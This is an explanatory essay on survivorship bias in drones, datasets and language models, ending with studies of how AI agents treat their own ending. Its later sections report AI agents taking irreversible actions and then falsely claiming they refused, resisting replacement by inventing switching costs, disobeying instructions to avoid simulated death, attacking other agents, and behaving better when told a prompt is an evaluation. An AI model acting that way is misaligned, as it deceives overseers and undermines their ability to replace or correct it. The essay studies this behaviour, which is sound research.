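Having a predictor isn't enough, because if one step in 1,000 is fatal, a predictor that always predicts the episode will continue is right 99.9% of the time. Engineers should test it on recorded failures alone and check whether c falls before the end. DreamerV3 simulates only 16 steps at a time and uses a separate value estimate for everything later, so that estimate should also fall before more distant failures. An agent with a bad predictor will greatly overestimate its reward, most of all for its most dangerous actions.

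### Failures missing from the logs

A correctly written program can still learn the wrong choice if the logs of crashes are missing. Suppose a company sends 1,000 drones over a mountain pass, and 100 of them crash and lose their logs. A completed flight over the pass scores 10 and a crash scores 0. A longer route through the valley is safe and scores 9.5. The pass is worth 9 on average, but all 900 surviving logs show a score of 10, so a learner that trains on them will choose the pass. Handling d correctly doesn't prevent this error, because d is 0 in every surviving log.

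*The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on checking the design of AI systems, describes survivorship bias as a case where both the data and the model lack information about failures. Inspecting the model or the logs won't reveal the gap. The company has to compare the number of logs with the number of departures, which its dispatchers know. It can then add a final record with d set to 1 for each drone that never returned.

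But a missing log doesn't always mean a crash, since a radio may have failed on a drone that landed safely. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) treated an interrupted process and a lost game as separate events. A coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, played games that could last many hours, and its process sometimes crashed or froze. A supervisor program restarted it after a crash or after 30 minutes without activity, up to ten times per game. The game, the record of play and the agent's files all survived, and the new process had to work out the current situation from them. When the agent lost a game, the software reset the level. If the researchers had counted every crash as a lost game, they would have discarded hours of progress.

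In *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* (2022), Gupta and MacAvaney measured the effect of discarding failures from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries that researchers use to train search engines. Its makers dropped the queries for which their annotators found no answer, between 38% and 45% of the total, although about two thirds of these probably had one. When Gupta and MacAvaney removed still more queries in the same way, the models they trained did up to 9.9% worse on more completely annotated data. No agent died in this experiment, so the result is only weak evidence about drones, but it shows that researchers can measure the damage by deliberately discarding more of the failures.

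A system trained on survivors tends to be overconfident where losses are heaviest. Damaged drones that made it home can help expose this problem because they are evidence of near misses. If a route has many near misses but no recorded crashes, an engineer should suspect that crashes are missing from the data.

### Survivorship bias in language models

Language models learn about death mostly from what people have written, including accident reports and obituaries, so their data describe many deaths of people other than the writer. Writers also leave things out. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that a model trained mostly on text about large companies that survived learns how companies behave given that they survive, and gets too little data about what happens in a crisis.

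Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for survivorship bias with 1,000 pairs of business questions. One version of a question might say that 93% of a manager's good suppliers and 92% of the bad ones have a certain feature. The other version gives only the figure for the good suppliers. The model then rates from 1 to 7 how important the feature is for telling good suppliers from bad ones. A model scores 0.5 if it answers 6 without the figure for the bad suppliers and 3 with it, and 0 if it gives the same answer both times.

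The average score was 0.41. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.82 and GPT-4o 0.79, so two of the most capable models in the test were also the most biased. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored −0.01, but this doesn't prove that it reasoned better, because a model that ignores the bad suppliers even when given their figure will also score about 0. These models are more than two years old, and newer ones may do better.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a related test but reports no results. Models would predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from what was known at the start. They may be too optimistic, because journals publish more successes than failures.

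### Language-model agents and their own endings

A language-model agent can shut itself down by typing a command. A user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, reported that the agent's command to kill processes called "node" crashed the whole tool, in effect killing the agent too. The model's training data surely covered such commands, but the model seems not to have applied the general rule to the program it was running in. This failure is close to the one Bensinger originally complained about in AIXI.

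A supervisor program could learn from this even though the crashed session couldn't. If the supervisor restarts the agent without recording the last command, the new session may well issue it again. Repeated restarts at the same point in a task are therefore a sign of this fault.

An agent's actions are stronger evidence of how it handles danger than what it writes about them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses pairs of similar tasks to test whether agents recognise when they should not act. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. These tests cover harm to a user's files or bookings, not the end of the agent, but anyone testing how an agent treats its own end should likewise check the action log before reading the agent's explanation.

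Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents in a simulated world where they died if they ran out of energy. In one experiment, they told the agents to fetch treasure from the north. Every GPT-4o agent obeyed when the path was safe, but only 33% did when they were warned in the prompt that they had to cross a poison zone and would die soon after stepping on it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time in both conditions.

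Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models pick up survival instincts from human writing, but the evidence is thin. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. The obedient agents also moved about 7 squares north through the poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they may have died before reaching the treasure. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure had no reason to enter the poison either.

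In another experiment, two starving agents could kill each other for energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the researchers added a sentence to tell it that it was a player in a simulation game. The researchers take this drop as a sign that the instinct is genuine, but the model could equally have been continuing whichever kind of story fit the prompt.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) used a larger and better controlled test. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, with the same performance figures both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model advised against the switch as the system in use but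 advised for it as the replacement. Most models had a rate above 40%. The highest was 77.7%, for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, and the lowest was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The models often invented switching costs when they were the system in use and dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. Reasoning before answering usually helped. The rate was 76.6% for one version of Qwen3-30B and 33.2% for the version that reasons first. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered these rates to 67.9% and 16.7%.

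Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that the rate doesn't show a model's motives. A lawyer who argues for whichever side is paying would also score high on this test, without any fear of death. A low rate can mislead too. When the researchers used real models and published benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any competitor, including some with lower scores. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B had a lower rate, 19.7%, when the prompt said this was an evaluation, so some models may behave better in the test than in use.

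These studies measure what agents do after someone tells them that an ending is coming. The researchers never asked the agents how likely their own end was. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether language-model agents underestimate the danger to themselves when all their evidence comes from survivors.

An experimenter could build a test from the drone company's logs. The experimenter would show agents the 900 logs from the pass, tell only half of the agents that 1,000 drones set out, and ask each agent to estimate the probability of a crash and choose a route. The drone would carry the only copy of the agent in some trials and a different program in others. Agents that estimate almost no risk because they don't ask about missing drones have survivorship bias. An agent that knows 1,000 drones set out and puts the risk at 10% for another program but zero for itself is conditioning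 on survival. If the agent gives 10% in both cases, the experimenter can raise the number of crashes to 900 and see whether the agent still flies over the pass for an extra half point.
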